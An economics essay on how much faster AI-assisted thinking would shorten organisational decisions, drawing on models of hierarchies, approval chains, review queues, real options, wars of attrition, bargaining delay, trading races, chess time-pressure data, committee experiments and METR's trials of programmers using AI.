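If the firm keeps the old tree, handovers still take 48 hours even when thinking is instant. But the firm split up the reading only because one person would have needed 1,024 hours to do it. A person who reads a hundred times faster can do it alone in about ten hours, with no handovers. Much of the coordination in an organisation exists because thinking is slow, and a firm that reorganises can drop that coordination. A study of how AI affects decision time in an unchanged organisation could therefore miss most of the eventual gain.

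Firms also split up work so that people can specialise. In 1994 the economists Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont modelled a firm in which people process a type of information faster the more of it they handle, so narrow jobs save processing time but require more communication. If AI makes everyone quick at everything, narrow jobs save less time and the firm needs fewer handovers.

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model of expertise, workers solve common problems themselves and pass rare ones up to specialists. They ask for help less often when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, and more often when communication becomes easier. Suppose workers meet 100 problems a week and send 7% of them to an expert who can handle ten a week. If an AI tool speeds up only the routine work, so that workers get through 200 problems a week, the expert receives 14 and the queue grows without limit. If the tool also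 answers half of the workers' hard questions, the expert still receives seven.

### Old information and larger firms

Delay is harmful partly because it makes information out of date. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, compares a central office that allocates resources to every shop with one that delegates to divisions. Each addition or multiplication takes one period. With 1,024 shops and no delegation, the central office uses data that is 14 periods old. With 32 divisions of 32 shops each, the divisions divide their own budgets using data that is nine periods old, but the centre's data is then 18 periods old.

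Van Zandt and Radner show that a summary can be worth less than the time it takes to read. In a fast-changing market, a manager may do better reading today's newspaper than a subordinate's digest of the past five days. In one of their examples, a single manager should make each decision alone, even if additional managers would work for nothing.

Faster thinking keeps information fresher, but firms may respond by growing. Van Zandt's preliminary draft *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (2002) finds that quicker managers lead to larger and more centralised firms. When processing time halves, its upper limit on a firm's size is squared, provided the wage cost of each task stays the same. The time to combine reports depends on the logarithm of their number, which doubles when the number is squared, so a firm that grew to the new limit would take exactly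 as long to combine its reports as before. Firms may stop growing well short of that limit, so saving no time is the pessimistic case.

A faster-changing environment instead favours smaller, more decentralised firms. Van Zandt suggests that both changes may happen at once, since each firm's rivals also process information faster. If managers think twice as fast and conditions also change twice as fast, information loses as much value on the way to the top as it did before.

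### Adding another approval

Many handovers exist because an organisation wants a second opinion, and a faster analyst doesn't remove those handovers. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how the arrangement of decision-makers affects the way those errors combine.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the basic arithmetic. If a project needs the approval of *n* people in turn, and each approves it with probability *p*, it gets through with probability *p*ⁿ. The table assumes that each person approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and that a good project gains one unit and a bad one loses one.

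| Approvals needed | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net gain from 5 good, 5 bad | Net gain from 2 good, 8 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 2.50 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 64% | 9% | 2.75 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 51% | 3% | 2.43 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 41% | 1% | 2.01 | 0.75 |

Each added approval blocks more bad projects, but also more good ones. When half the proposals are good, two approvals work best, because a third approval would lose more by blocking good projects than it would gain by blocking bad ones. When only one in five proposals is good, three approvals work best.

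This is another way faster thinking can slow decisions down. If easier drafting brings in weaker proposals, a sensible organisation adds a level of approval. Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best number of levels rises when the mix of projects gets worse and when each evaluation costs less, so cheaper checking can lengthen the chain too.

But cheaper evaluation may also shorten the delay, because it makes simultaneous review affordable. In a three-level chain, the second and third reviewers see only what the earlier ones passed, so a bad project gets about 1.4 evaluations on average and a good one about 2.4. A committee of three that requires unanimity accepts the same projects. It always performs three evaluations, but its members work at the same time, so it finishes in the time of one. Sah and Stiglitz find that the committee has the smallest delay cost and the chain the largest. As evaluations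 get cheaper, the case for the chain weakens, unless the senior person will only review projects that the others have passed.

### When checking cannot keep up

If the analysts in the earlier example become twice as fast, they send 14 proposals a week to a reviewer who can handle ten. The simple queue model assumes that the reviewer works at the same pace and depth whatever happens. Under that assumption, the backlog grows by about four proposals a week, and after ten weeks a new proposal waits a month.

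Reviewers may instead spend less time on each proposal as the pile grows. To bring the time in review back to a third of a week, this reviewer would have to get through 17 proposals a week, spending 59% as much time on each as before. The whole decision then takes 0.83 weeks instead of 1.33, a pass-through of 0.68.

The office could also stop checking half of its proposals. If it reviews seven as carefully as before and lets the other seven through, the average decision takes 0.67 weeks. That is exactly half the original time, so the pass-through is one.

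*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes shallow checking in software teams where AI agents write code and a person must approve each change. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when changes arrive faster than anyone can understand them, approval becomes a ritual. The reviewer sees that the automated tests passed and signs. The record looks the same as if the reviewer had read the code, but no one with the authority to approve the change understands it.

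They also argue that adding automated tests makes this worse. A test result takes a second to read and the code takes much longer, so a reviewer short of time will look at more test results and less code. Reviewers who get used to reading only test results also become less able to judge the code itself.

The claim that review collapses suddenly past a threshold needs data, because it assumes that understanding a change takes a minimum amount of time. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data and say that their argument needs none. A reviewer with five minutes may still catch the worst mistakes. Their argument about tests also leaves out the errors that tests catch, and this benefit could outweigh the loss of human attention. The conditions they set are also narrow, since every change must need its own approval and managers must favour volume over depth. They propose relaxing the first condition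 by making somebody responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system. That person could read a sample closely instead of glancing at everything.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that firms will often skip the check. They compare the cost of having AI do a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of having a person verify the result:

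Cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, but an investor in a start-up may wait years. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can predict some of the outcome. But experts also charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, checking gets more expensive.

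A firm can safely hand a task to AI when AI does it for less than a person's wage and checking the work costs less than the firm is willing to pay. When only the first condition holds, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI anyway, because doing so becomes "privately rational". In an invented example, an unchecked AI decision earns a firm $100 but carries a 2% chance of $4,000 in damage, and a $30 check would remove the risk. A firm that pays for all the damage should check, since it then makes $70 on average rather than $20. If the firm pays for only a quarter of the damage, it makes $80 on average by skipping the check. The prediction therefore depends as much on liability law as on AI, and Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that would make the firm pay for the damage.

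Their claim that human verification becomes the limit on the whole economy is partly a matter of definition, because they reclassify any check a machine can carry out, such as a software test, as execution. "Verification" then covers only the checks that machines can't yet do, and how much of it remains is an empirical question. Their formula for the cost of checking leaves out computing power, although they allow that better monitoring tools could shorten feedback time.

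### How much checking AI can take over

The checker can use AI as well. If an AI system screens 35 proposals a week and reliably settles 28 of them, the reviewer still sees only seven a week and the queue stays as short as before, while the office handles five times the volume. Measured review times are needed to tell whether real reviewers' workloads are being reduced in this way.

How reliably a second reviewer catches errors depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers' errors are independent, so requiring two approvals lets through 9% of bad projects, compared with 30% for one. If the second reviewer is an exact copy of the first and sees the same material, it makes the same mistakes, and 30% still get through. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots will create false confidence. The problem shrinks when the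 check draws on something outside the model that wrote the answer, such as a program that recalculates a budget. The errors of two different AI models probably fall somewhere between fully independent and identical.

Copies of one AI system are too alike to give good second opinions, but that likeness also helps them work together. They can share everything they have read, so a handover that takes people a day might take them seconds. If AI agents did all the reading in the 1,024-report example and needed only one handover to a person, who had authority to act, the decision time would fall from 70 hours to a little over eight, nearly all of it spent on that handover.

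Chaining reduces the number of human checks further. Mert Demirer and co-authors model work as a sequence of steps in which a person has to inspect AI output before taking over from it. When AI does several neighbouring steps in a row, the person needs to check only the final result. If each check takes half an hour, ten steps require five hours of checking when a person checks after every step, and half an hour when AI does all ten in a row. It can even make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, because the steps on both sides of it are already automated.

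Liang gives the main reason chains have to stop somewhere. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of ten succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of 100 only 37%. To keep each stretch at least 80% likely to succeed, a person would have to check the work every 22 steps. The number of checks is therefore proportional to the length of the task. Liang argues that the same is true of the work of specifying what is wanted where the AI can't guess it, and of correcting the AI's errors. Better AI reduces the effort per step, but the total effort remains proportional to the task's length.

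That limits speed less than it seems to. The number of steps in a decision of a given size doesn't grow, so its timing depends on the effort per step. By Liang's formula, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step widens the gap between checks from 22 steps to 223, which removes nine-tenths of the checks, though Liang regards each such improvement as costly to engineer.

The need to specify what people want is harder to remove. In Liang's simulations, the AI can't predict what the person wants for 30% of the choices in a typical task. A much more capable agent cuts human effort from 0.84 units per choice to 0.36. An agent that never made a mistake and needed no checking would still leave 0.30, because the person would still have to specify what they want for those choices. Human effort could therefore fall by a factor of 2.8 at most. Liang assumed the 30% rather than measuring it, and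 the share may be close to zero for decisions that resemble many earlier ones.

Liang also expects the best team size to shrink as agents improve, because each person will produce more for the others to keep up with. The handover example also suggests smaller teams, for a slightly different reason. Liang thinks the assumption most likely to fail is that an AI system learns nothing about the person's wishes during the task. If the system learned enough from each answer that its chance of needing another question fell in inverse proportion to the number of choices already made, a task with 1,000 choices would need about seven questions instead of 300.

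## Models of waiting: delay that more thought cannot shorten

A proposal in a reviewer's queue waits because the reviewer is busy. Other decisions wait even though no work on them remains, either because an important fact isn't available yet or because each side hopes the other will give in first. Economists have models of the last two kinds of waiting, and of the opposite case, in which people hurry because the first to act wins.

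### Waiting for news

A company can study a market as hard as it likes and still not know next year's price. Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, treated the timing of an investment that nobody can undo as a trade-off between the extra return from committing early and the information gained by waiting. The working paper behind it, Bernanke (1980), gives the rule. Commit now only if:

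Cost of one period's delay > chance that the next period's news reveals a mistake × size of the mistake

The standard example is a widget factory. It appears in Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, and Pindyck later wrote the best-known textbook on the subject with Avinash Dixit. Siddiqui (2011), in *TIØ 1*, a set of lecture slides on energy markets, uses the same example with the amounts doubled. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year the price will be either 300 or 100 for ever, with equal chance, and the interest rate is 10%. An income of 200 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today, so:

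Build now = −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600

Wait, and build only if the price rises = ½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/0.1) = 773

Building now is profitable, but waiting a year is worth 173 more. Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. Waiting loses 200 in sales but saves about 145 by postponing the payment, for a net cost of about 55. It also has a one-in-two chance of avoiding a factory that would have lost 455 from next year on, a benefit worth 227 on average.

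Only the bad outcome affects the choice. If the high price were 400 instead of 300, building now and waiting would gain the same amount, so waiting would still be worth 173 more. If the low price were 150 instead of 100, the firm should build at once, because the factory would be profitable even at the low price and the news couldn't change the decision.

The firm can finish its analysis long before the price changes, so making that analysis ten times faster still leaves the decision a year away, a pass-through of zero. Faster analysis could even delay the decision. Pindyck notes that business schools usually teach students to invest whenever a project is worth at least its cost, a rule that ignores the option to wait. Suppose a firm used to follow that rule and build after a month's analysis. If thinking ten times faster lets it work out that waiting is better, it now decides after twelve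 months instead of one, a pass-through of −1.08, and is better off despite the delay.

Real prices don't settle after one change. In Siddiqui's version with a second price change a year later, the current price above which the firm should build at once rises from 249 to 301. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let both the benefits and the cost of a project fluctuate continuously, and found that for reasonable assumptions it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If a project is just worth its cost today and the ratio of benefits to cost grows by about 5% a year, the wait averages around 14 years.

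Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the theory explained both the size and the timing of capacity investments by Canadian copper mines, while the data were inconsistent with the business-school rule. Copper mining is close to an ideal case for the theory, though, because copper prices swing widely and mines cannot be moved.

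A firm can sometimes commit to part of a decision now and delay only the rest. In another of Siddiqui's examples, a power company needs 100 megawatts of new capacity in each of two years. A single large coal plant would cost $579 million in present value, including running costs, and two small oil plants would cost $611 million. But if the company builds one oil plant now and chooses the second plant after seeing next year's oil price, the expected cost falls to $555 million.

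Waiting also brings no new information when the firm can learn only by acting. If it can't learn what a factory costs to build until it starts building, it may do better to begin the first phase straight away.

### How good a forecast has to be

Some of next year's news may already be predictable from today's evidence, such as competitors' building permits or customers' order books, and faster reasoning could help the firm predict it. The table extends the factory example by giving the firm a forecast of the price change before it chooses today.

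| Accuracy of the forecast | Build now, after a forecast rise | Wait, after a forecast rise | Value of the project before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 600 | 773 | 773 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 1,236 | 773 |
| 95% | 1,500 | 1,468 | 789 |
| 100% | 1,600 | 1,545 | 800 |

A forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing here, because the firm would wait whatever the forecast was. The forecast becomes useful above 88% accuracy, where the chance of a mistake is small enough to justify building at once to save 55. Even then, the firm builds at once only when a rise is forecast, and waits to make sure when a fall is forecast. Perfect foresight would end the wait but add only 27 to the value of the project.

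Better forecasts therefore shorten some decisions a great deal, but the time saved comes all at once when accuracy reaches a threshold, rather than in proportion to the thinking behind the forecast. The threshold depends on the cost of delay. If a year's delay cost 150 instead of 55, a forecast with 67% accuracy would be enough.

### Waiting for the other side to give in

Two departments want to run the same project. Winning is worth 100 to each, and each loses 5 for every week the stalemate lasts. Both understand the situation completely, and each would rather the other gave up. Economists call this a war of attrition, a model they took from biologists studying animals that fight over a prize.

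Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, works out how long each side holds out. Let *V* be the value of winning and *c* the cost of staying in for one unit of time. For a department to be willing either to quit or to continue, the cost of one more week must equal the value of winning times the chance that the other side quits that week:

*c* = *V* × chance of the other side quitting

So each side quits at a rate of *c*/*V*, here 5% a week. Either side can end the stalemate by quitting, so it ends at twice that rate and lasts *V*/(2*c*), or ten weeks, on average. Each department has lost an average of 50 by the end, and their combined average loss of 100 equals the project's value to the winner.

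The formula has no term for thinking time. If the two departments spend a week on analysis before the stalemate starts, the whole decision takes 11 weeks on average. If the analysis were ten times faster, the decision would take 10.1 weeks on average, a pass-through of 0.04.

Faster thinking could still matter indirectly if it changed *V* or *c*. Doubling the weekly cost of a stalemate halves its length. But Levin points out that doubling both the prize and the cost changes nothing, so if AI raised the project's value and the cost of delay by the same factor, the departments would hold out just as long.

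The model also has equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which neither side can gain by changing its own plan) where one side gives up immediately because it expects the other never to. In the ten-week version, if winning is worth 5 to one side and 10 to the other, the side that cares less oddly wins two-thirds of the time. Levin suggests that it might be more realistic for the weaker side to quit at the start, so there may be no stalemate when both sides agree on who is weaker.

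### Why governments put off reforms

The best-known application of the model is to countries that let inflation and debt build up for years although everybody agrees that taxes must rise. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) describes two interest groups that suffer from the instability, where the first to give in pays more than half of the new taxes. Neither knows how badly the other is suffering. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that the other isn't suffering enough to have given in already. The groups can learn this only by waiting, so no amount of analysis could reveal it on the first day.

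Alesina and Drazen show that the delay disappears if the two groups would share the taxes equally and grows as the split becomes more uneven. It also disappears if everyone knows which group is suffering more, because that group then gives in at once. Measures that make inflation easier to live with, such as linking wages to prices, prolong the delay.

The main historical example is France after the First World War. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes instead, and Socialists wanted a tax on capital. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and money left the country. Raymond Poincaré's successful programme of 1926 closely resembled the one he had put forward in 1924. The analysis had been done two years before the decision, and in the meantime the right had gained the power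 to push the programme through. Britain also had a large deficit, but the Conservatives dominated there and the budget was under control much sooner.

These cases fit the theory because Alesina and Drazen chose them to motivate it, and both accept that no single model explains every delay. A programme might also fail in 1924 and succeed in 1926 because politicians needed two more years of inflation to be convinced. Either way, drafting the programme faster would have saved very little time.

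### Silence as a bargaining move

Waiting can show strength in a negotiation. A buyer has little reason to believe a seller who says she values her house highly, since every seller would like to say so. But a seller who really does value her house highly loses less when the sale is delayed, so she can prove it by waiting. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) opens with a newspaper report of a 1969 meeting in Korea at which an American and a North Korean general sat silently with folded arms for four and a half hours, until one of them walked out.

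Cramton builds on Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, who let bargainers choose how long to wait before making an offer. Suppose the seller has made an offer that reveals what the house is worth to her. A keen buyer accepts. A less keen buyer stays silent for a while and then makes a lower offer, which the seller accepts because the silence has convinced her. If the two sides can exchange offers almost instantly, Cramton's formula for the length of the silence becomes:

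Delay = ln(*G*/*g*) / *r*

Here *g* is what the buyer would gain from trading, *G* is what a buyer who was undecided about the seller's offer would gain, and *r* is the rate at which delay reduces the value of the deal. If a deal loses 10% of its value per week and the buyer would gain half as much as the undecided buyer, he has to wait about seven weeks. His counter-offer may be ready on the first afternoon, but sending it then would make him look eager to trade.

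This result depends on bargainers being able to choose to wait. Cramton describes an earlier group of models in which bargainers take turns at fixed intervals and can't make that choice. In those models, under certain conditions, the delay before agreement vanishes as the intervals shrink to zero, so faster thinking and faster messages would speed up agreement in proportion. Admati and Perry find that when bargainers can choose to wait, the delay remains no matter how short the minimum interval is.

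Most negotiators can delay a reply, which favours Admati and Perry's version. However, Cramton's equilibrium is only one of many, and it requires that negotiators can't improve their own offers before hearing back. A rule that forces both sides to reply within a day would remove the signal, but it might make it harder for them to learn what the deal is worth to each other.

### When it pays to go first

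In the models described so far, the reward goes to whoever waits longest. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, instead study two firms that each gain by adopting a new technology before the other. The technology gets cheaper over time, so both would like to wait, but neither wants to adopt second.

Take a machine that costs 2,000 today and gets about 10% cheaper each year, again with 10% interest. The first firm to buy one earns 200 a year until the second firm does too, and then each earns 100. Putting these numbers into the model as Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, sets it out gives the following dates:

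| | Buys after (years) | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| First firm, if its place is guaranteed | 6.9 | 250 |
| First firm, if either can go first | 2.9 | 125 |
| Second firm | 13.9 | 125 |

If a firm planned to buy the machine after 6.9 years, its rival would buy slightly earlier, so the firm would plan to buy earlier still. The planned date keeps moving earlier until it reaches 2.9 years, when the machine is so expensive that buying first is worth no more than buying second. Rivalry makes the first purchase happen 2.4 times sooner without anyone thinking faster, and halves its value.

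If both firms start thinking ten times faster, the purchase date doesn't change, because they already had nearly three years to do the analysis and the machine's price determines when they buy. Thinking speed matters if the machine is already cheap enough when it goes on sale. Both firms then want it immediately, and whichever finishes the analysis first gets the better position.

Fudenberg and Tirole show that if going first brings only a small advantage, two rival firms can both wait and adopt a new technology together at a late date that suits them better. Steg adds that this can happen even with a small, continuing risk that one firm will adopt before the other.

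### The speed race in financial trading

Stock markets provide a clear example of a race to act first. The prices of a futures contract and a fund that track the same American share index should move together. When the futures price jumps, the fund's price takes a moment to follow, and a trader who is quick enough can buy the fund, sell the futures contract and keep the difference.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) measured these gaps with millisecond data in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. According to a Richmond Fed summary, the median gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from a gap stayed the same. The size of a gap depends on how far the first price has moved, while the traders' speed determines only who collects the profit. A firm that doubled its speed could take profits from its rivals, but it gained no advantage if they all doubled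 their speed too.

Races have since become even shorter. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used exchange records that include failed attempts to trade, so they could see losers as well as winners. They found about one race per minute for each share in London's FTSE 100 index, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

Trading decisions can speed up this much because very little happens between noticing the gap and acting on it. The firm checks its program and authorises it to trade beforehand, so each trade needs no review or meeting. Because almost all the remaining time is reaction time, pass-through should be close to one.

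Budish and colleagues propose ending the race by adding a delay. Exchanges now process orders one at a time as they arrive. Under "frequent batch auctions", an exchange would instead collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trade them all at a single price. A trader who is one millisecond faster than the rest would have an advantage only when news arrived in the last millisecond before an auction, or about 1% of the time. Otherwise, traders would have to compete on price. This institutional limit would bring pass-through close to zero for anyone who can already react within a tenth of a second. Most investors would not notice the extra wait.

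### When rivalry raises pass-through

The threat of a rival can make building the factory now better than waiting. Suppose the market has room for only one factory, and a competitor may build it during the coming year whatever happens to the price. Building now is worth 600 to the firm. If the chance that the competitor builds is 10%, waiting is worth 695, so the firm should wait. If the chance is 30%, waiting is worth only 541, so the firm should build now. Building now becomes the better choice when the chance rises above about 22%.

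Below 22%, the decision takes a year however fast the firm thinks, but above 22% the firm commits as soon as its analysis is ready. If the analysis takes a month, thinking ten times faster cuts the decision time to three days, a pass-through of one. Because the firm commits before seeing the price, half the time it ends up with a factory it wishes it hadn't built.

Rivalry can similarly affect how long people think. In the model of a single decider whose returns to thought fade slowly, thinking ten times faster made decisions only about three times faster. If rivals also speed up and each day of delay becomes ten times as harmful, the same formula predicts decisions ten times faster and no better than before.

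Competition has much less effect on how far faster thinking speeds up decisions when the reward goes to the side that holds out. Two firms negotiating a joint venture may both want to launch before a third company does, while each still waits for the other to accept a smaller share. Competition from the third company raises the cost of each week of delay, and if it doubles that cost, the stalemate lasts half as long. But the firms still spend the remaining time waiting for each other to give in, and faster analysis would hardly shorten it.

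## Experiments and records of people deciding against the clock

Professional chess provides some of the best records of people trading time against quality. The clock records how long a player thought about each move, and researchers can use a chess program much stronger than any human to check whether there was a better one. As in the models of a single decision-maker, nearly all of the decision time is spent thinking.

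### Why quick moves tend to be good ones

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* uses 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament chess games in which each player had at least two hours. It leaves out the first 15 moves, which professionals play largely from memory. Players thought for 2.7 minutes per move on average and chose the move a chess program preferred 57% of the time. Among moves by the same player in the same game, each extra minute of thought was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of choosing the program's move.

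The players may still have benefited from thinking longer, because harder positions can take more time and still produce worse moves. Suppose a player spends one minute on each easy position and finds the best move 80% of the time. In hard positions, she would find it 30% of the time after one minute and 40% after five, so she takes five. Her five-minute moves are then right half as often as her one-minute moves, even though the extra four minutes helped.

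To account for difficulty, the paper measures how many positions the program had to search and how far the best move was ahead of the second best. Each extra minute was still associated with a 1.6-point drop when these measures and the time left on the clock were held fixed. The published version, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026), finds the same pattern in more than 215,000 moves, including games with much shorter time limits. The pattern also appears when the benchmark is a program trained to play like a human. The paper's explanation is that a position can be hard for a particular player in ways that the program's measures miss. This fits the sampling models, in which people who are free to stop decide soonest when the evidence is clear.

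Experience probably helps too. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) compared professional chess players with a program limited to roughly human strength. When the players moved quickly, they departed from the program's choices more often, yet played better. A professional who has seen thousands of similar positions may know something that a few minutes of calculation wouldn't reveal.

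The time left on the clock has a separate effect. Players with ten more minutes left spent about 57 seconds longer on a move, and players with more time left made slightly worse moves overall. But among moves that took equally long, in positions of similar difficulty, players with more time left did better. An extra half hour on the clock was associated with an increase of about 1.8 percentage points in the chance of finding the best move.

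Sunde and his co-authors suggest that these players were under less stress. I think another selection effect could also explain it. A player with an hour left who moves after two minutes has probably found a move he likes, while a player with three minutes left may move because he is running out of time.

World championship chess games help to separate moves made quickly by choice from those made quickly because time is short. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, studied 11 title matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and more time after that. Players averaged over six minutes a move early in the middle of the game and under two minutes for moves 36 to 40. Moves made in under a minute usually weakened a player's position less than slower ones did, but they became much worse just before the 40-move limit. After the limit,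 players slowed down and made fewer serious errors.

The number of errors can also be misleading. The world champions made the fewest mistakes on their quickest moves and more on their slowest, but the mistakes on quick moves tended to be larger. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the extra thought may have prevented worse errors in difficult positions.

### What a shorter time limit does to quality

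Tournament rules are a better test than players' own choices, because the organisers set the time limit before anyone knows which positions will come up. In 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared the same grandmasters in slow and rapid games. The table takes their error rates from Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. Vidulich and Tsang compared 20 grandmasters in slow and blitz games, matching each player's opponents across the two tournaments.

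| Games | Average time per move | Errors per 1,000 moves | Average loss per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst, slow | About 3 minutes | 5.02 | – |
| Chabris and Hearst, rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 | – |
| Vidulich and Tsang, slow | 3 minutes | 200 | 0.20 |
| Vidulich and Tsang, blitz | 7.5 seconds | 270 | 0.38 |

The error rates differ so much because Chabris and Hearst generally counted only moves that lost at least one and a half pawns' worth of advantage, while Vidulich and Tsang counted every move that the program could improve on.

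Chabris and Hearst considered the loss of quality in rapid games substantial. Gobet disagrees, noting that players had less than a sixth of the usual time but made only about 37% more blunders. He would expect a larger increase if grandmasters relied mainly on working through possible moves, so he takes this as support for the view that they rely mainly on recognising familiar patterns.

Whoever is right about the psychology, the same figures can give a rough value for *a*, the number that describes how quickly errors fall with more thinking. On the long-tailed curve used earlier for a single decision-maker, errors are proportional to 1/*t*^*a*. Vidulich and Tsang's players had 24 times less time in blitz and lost 1.9 times as much per move, so:

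*a* = ln(1.9) / ln(24) = 0.20

The same calculation for Chabris and Hearst, with a sixfold difference in time, gives *a* = 0.17. If those rapid games took about a minute a move, as Vidulich and Tsang describe, *a* would be 0.28. At *a* = 0.2, doubling the thinking time removes about 13% of the errors.

For someone whose losses grow steadily with delay, that curve gives a pass-through of *a*/(*a* + 1), or 0.17. If such a person could think ten times faster, they would do best to decide about 1.5 times faster, doing nearly seven times as much reasoning per decision and making about a third fewer errors. A tournament player has less reason to finish early. He can spend any time saved on later moves, so the game may take as long as before.

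Two time limits are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the calculation assumes that errors would eventually disappear if players had unlimited time. It also averages over positions where thinking helps a lot and others where it hardly helps. In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find a move while thinking aloud, and compared each player's first idea with the final choice. According to Vidulich and Tsang's summary, the final choices were better, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea in 73% of the easy positions but only 22% of the hard ones. For the weaker players, the figures were 50% and 25%.

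Skill also affects how much time pressure matters. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than long-term strategy, particularly when they had to choose quickly. The *a* of 0.2 comes from some of the world's best players, and weaker players might gain more from extra time.

### Do committees take longer?

A chess player can choose a move without anyone else's agreement. The economists Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan tested the common belief that groups decide more slowly than individuals. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2001) describes two experiments in which Princeton students played both alone and in groups of five.

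The first experiment used a computerised urn that started with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At an unannounced moment, the mix changed to 70% of one colour. Players saw one ball drawn at a time and had to say which colour had become more common. They lost points for every draw they waited after the change, so they had to weigh the risk of a wrong answer against the delay.

In the second experiment, players ran the monetary policy of a simulated economy. A hidden change in demand pushed unemployment and inflation away from their targets, and players had to notice the change and adjust the interest rate. They lost points each time they adjusted the rate, which discouraged them from reacting to every random movement.

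Groups outscored individuals by a few per cent, and by almost the same margin in both experiments. Blinder and Morgan found no significant difference in how long groups and individuals waited before deciding, whether groups needed a majority or unanimity. The 2005 version, *Are two heads better than one?*, adds that groups did not simply follow their average, median or best member, so discussion seems to have helped.

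For *Committees Versus Individuals*, economists at the Bank of England ran their own interest-rate game with students from the London School of Economics and also found that committees made better decisions than individuals. Committees did better partly because members could outvote bad players, and apparently also because they learned from one another's choices. Blinder and Morgan's follow-up, *Leadership in Groups*, found that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and that appointing a leader didn't help. Morgan recruited 200 undergraduates for the follow-up, according to Newswise's *Study Suggests Role of Chief Economist May Be Inflated*.

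These results count against the idea that groups need more evidence before they act. They are much weaker evidence about calendar time, because Blinder and Morgan measured delay in draws from the urn and in simulated quarters. A group that argued for ten minutes between two draws lost no points for it. Faster thinking would also have made little difference to delay measured this way, since even an instant thinker would need to see enough balls drawn.

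The laboratory groups also avoided most of the delays that real committees face. Their members were already together and saw the same numbers, and their decisions took effect at once. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, about six and a half weeks apart. When news arrives at a random time, the next scheduled meeting is therefore more than three weeks away on average, though the committee can call an emergency meeting.

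The students also shared a goal, since all of them gained from a higher group score. They could disagree about whether the economy had changed, but nobody had a reason to hold out. That may be why requiring unanimity didn't slow them down. In a dispute like the French one over who should pay higher taxes, a unanimity rule would let each side block a decision, and each would have a reason to do so.

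Quick agreement isn't always a good sign. *Committees Versus Individuals* cites experiments from 1971 in which the groups that did best on complex tasks were often the ones that disagreed most at the start. If committee members used faster analysis to agree on a recommendation before meeting, they might save time but lose some of the benefit of discussing it.

### People working with AI

Trials of people with and without AI address the question more directly, because AI speeds up part of the thinking and the trials measure the effect on the whole task. The best known, now mainly of historical interest, was run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. Before the trial they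 had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, so the AI had less to add.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although the margins of error for both groups included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks.

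Neither trial measured how much AI sped up the thinking itself. If we assume it made thinking five times faster, pass-through would be −0.11 in the first trial and 0.12 for the returning programmers in the second. The change of sign within about a year is a good reason not to treat either number as a fixed property of AI-assisted work. The programmers' mistaken belief also shows a problem with surveys. People who are slower but feel faster will report time savings, so surveys are a poor substitute for timing the work.

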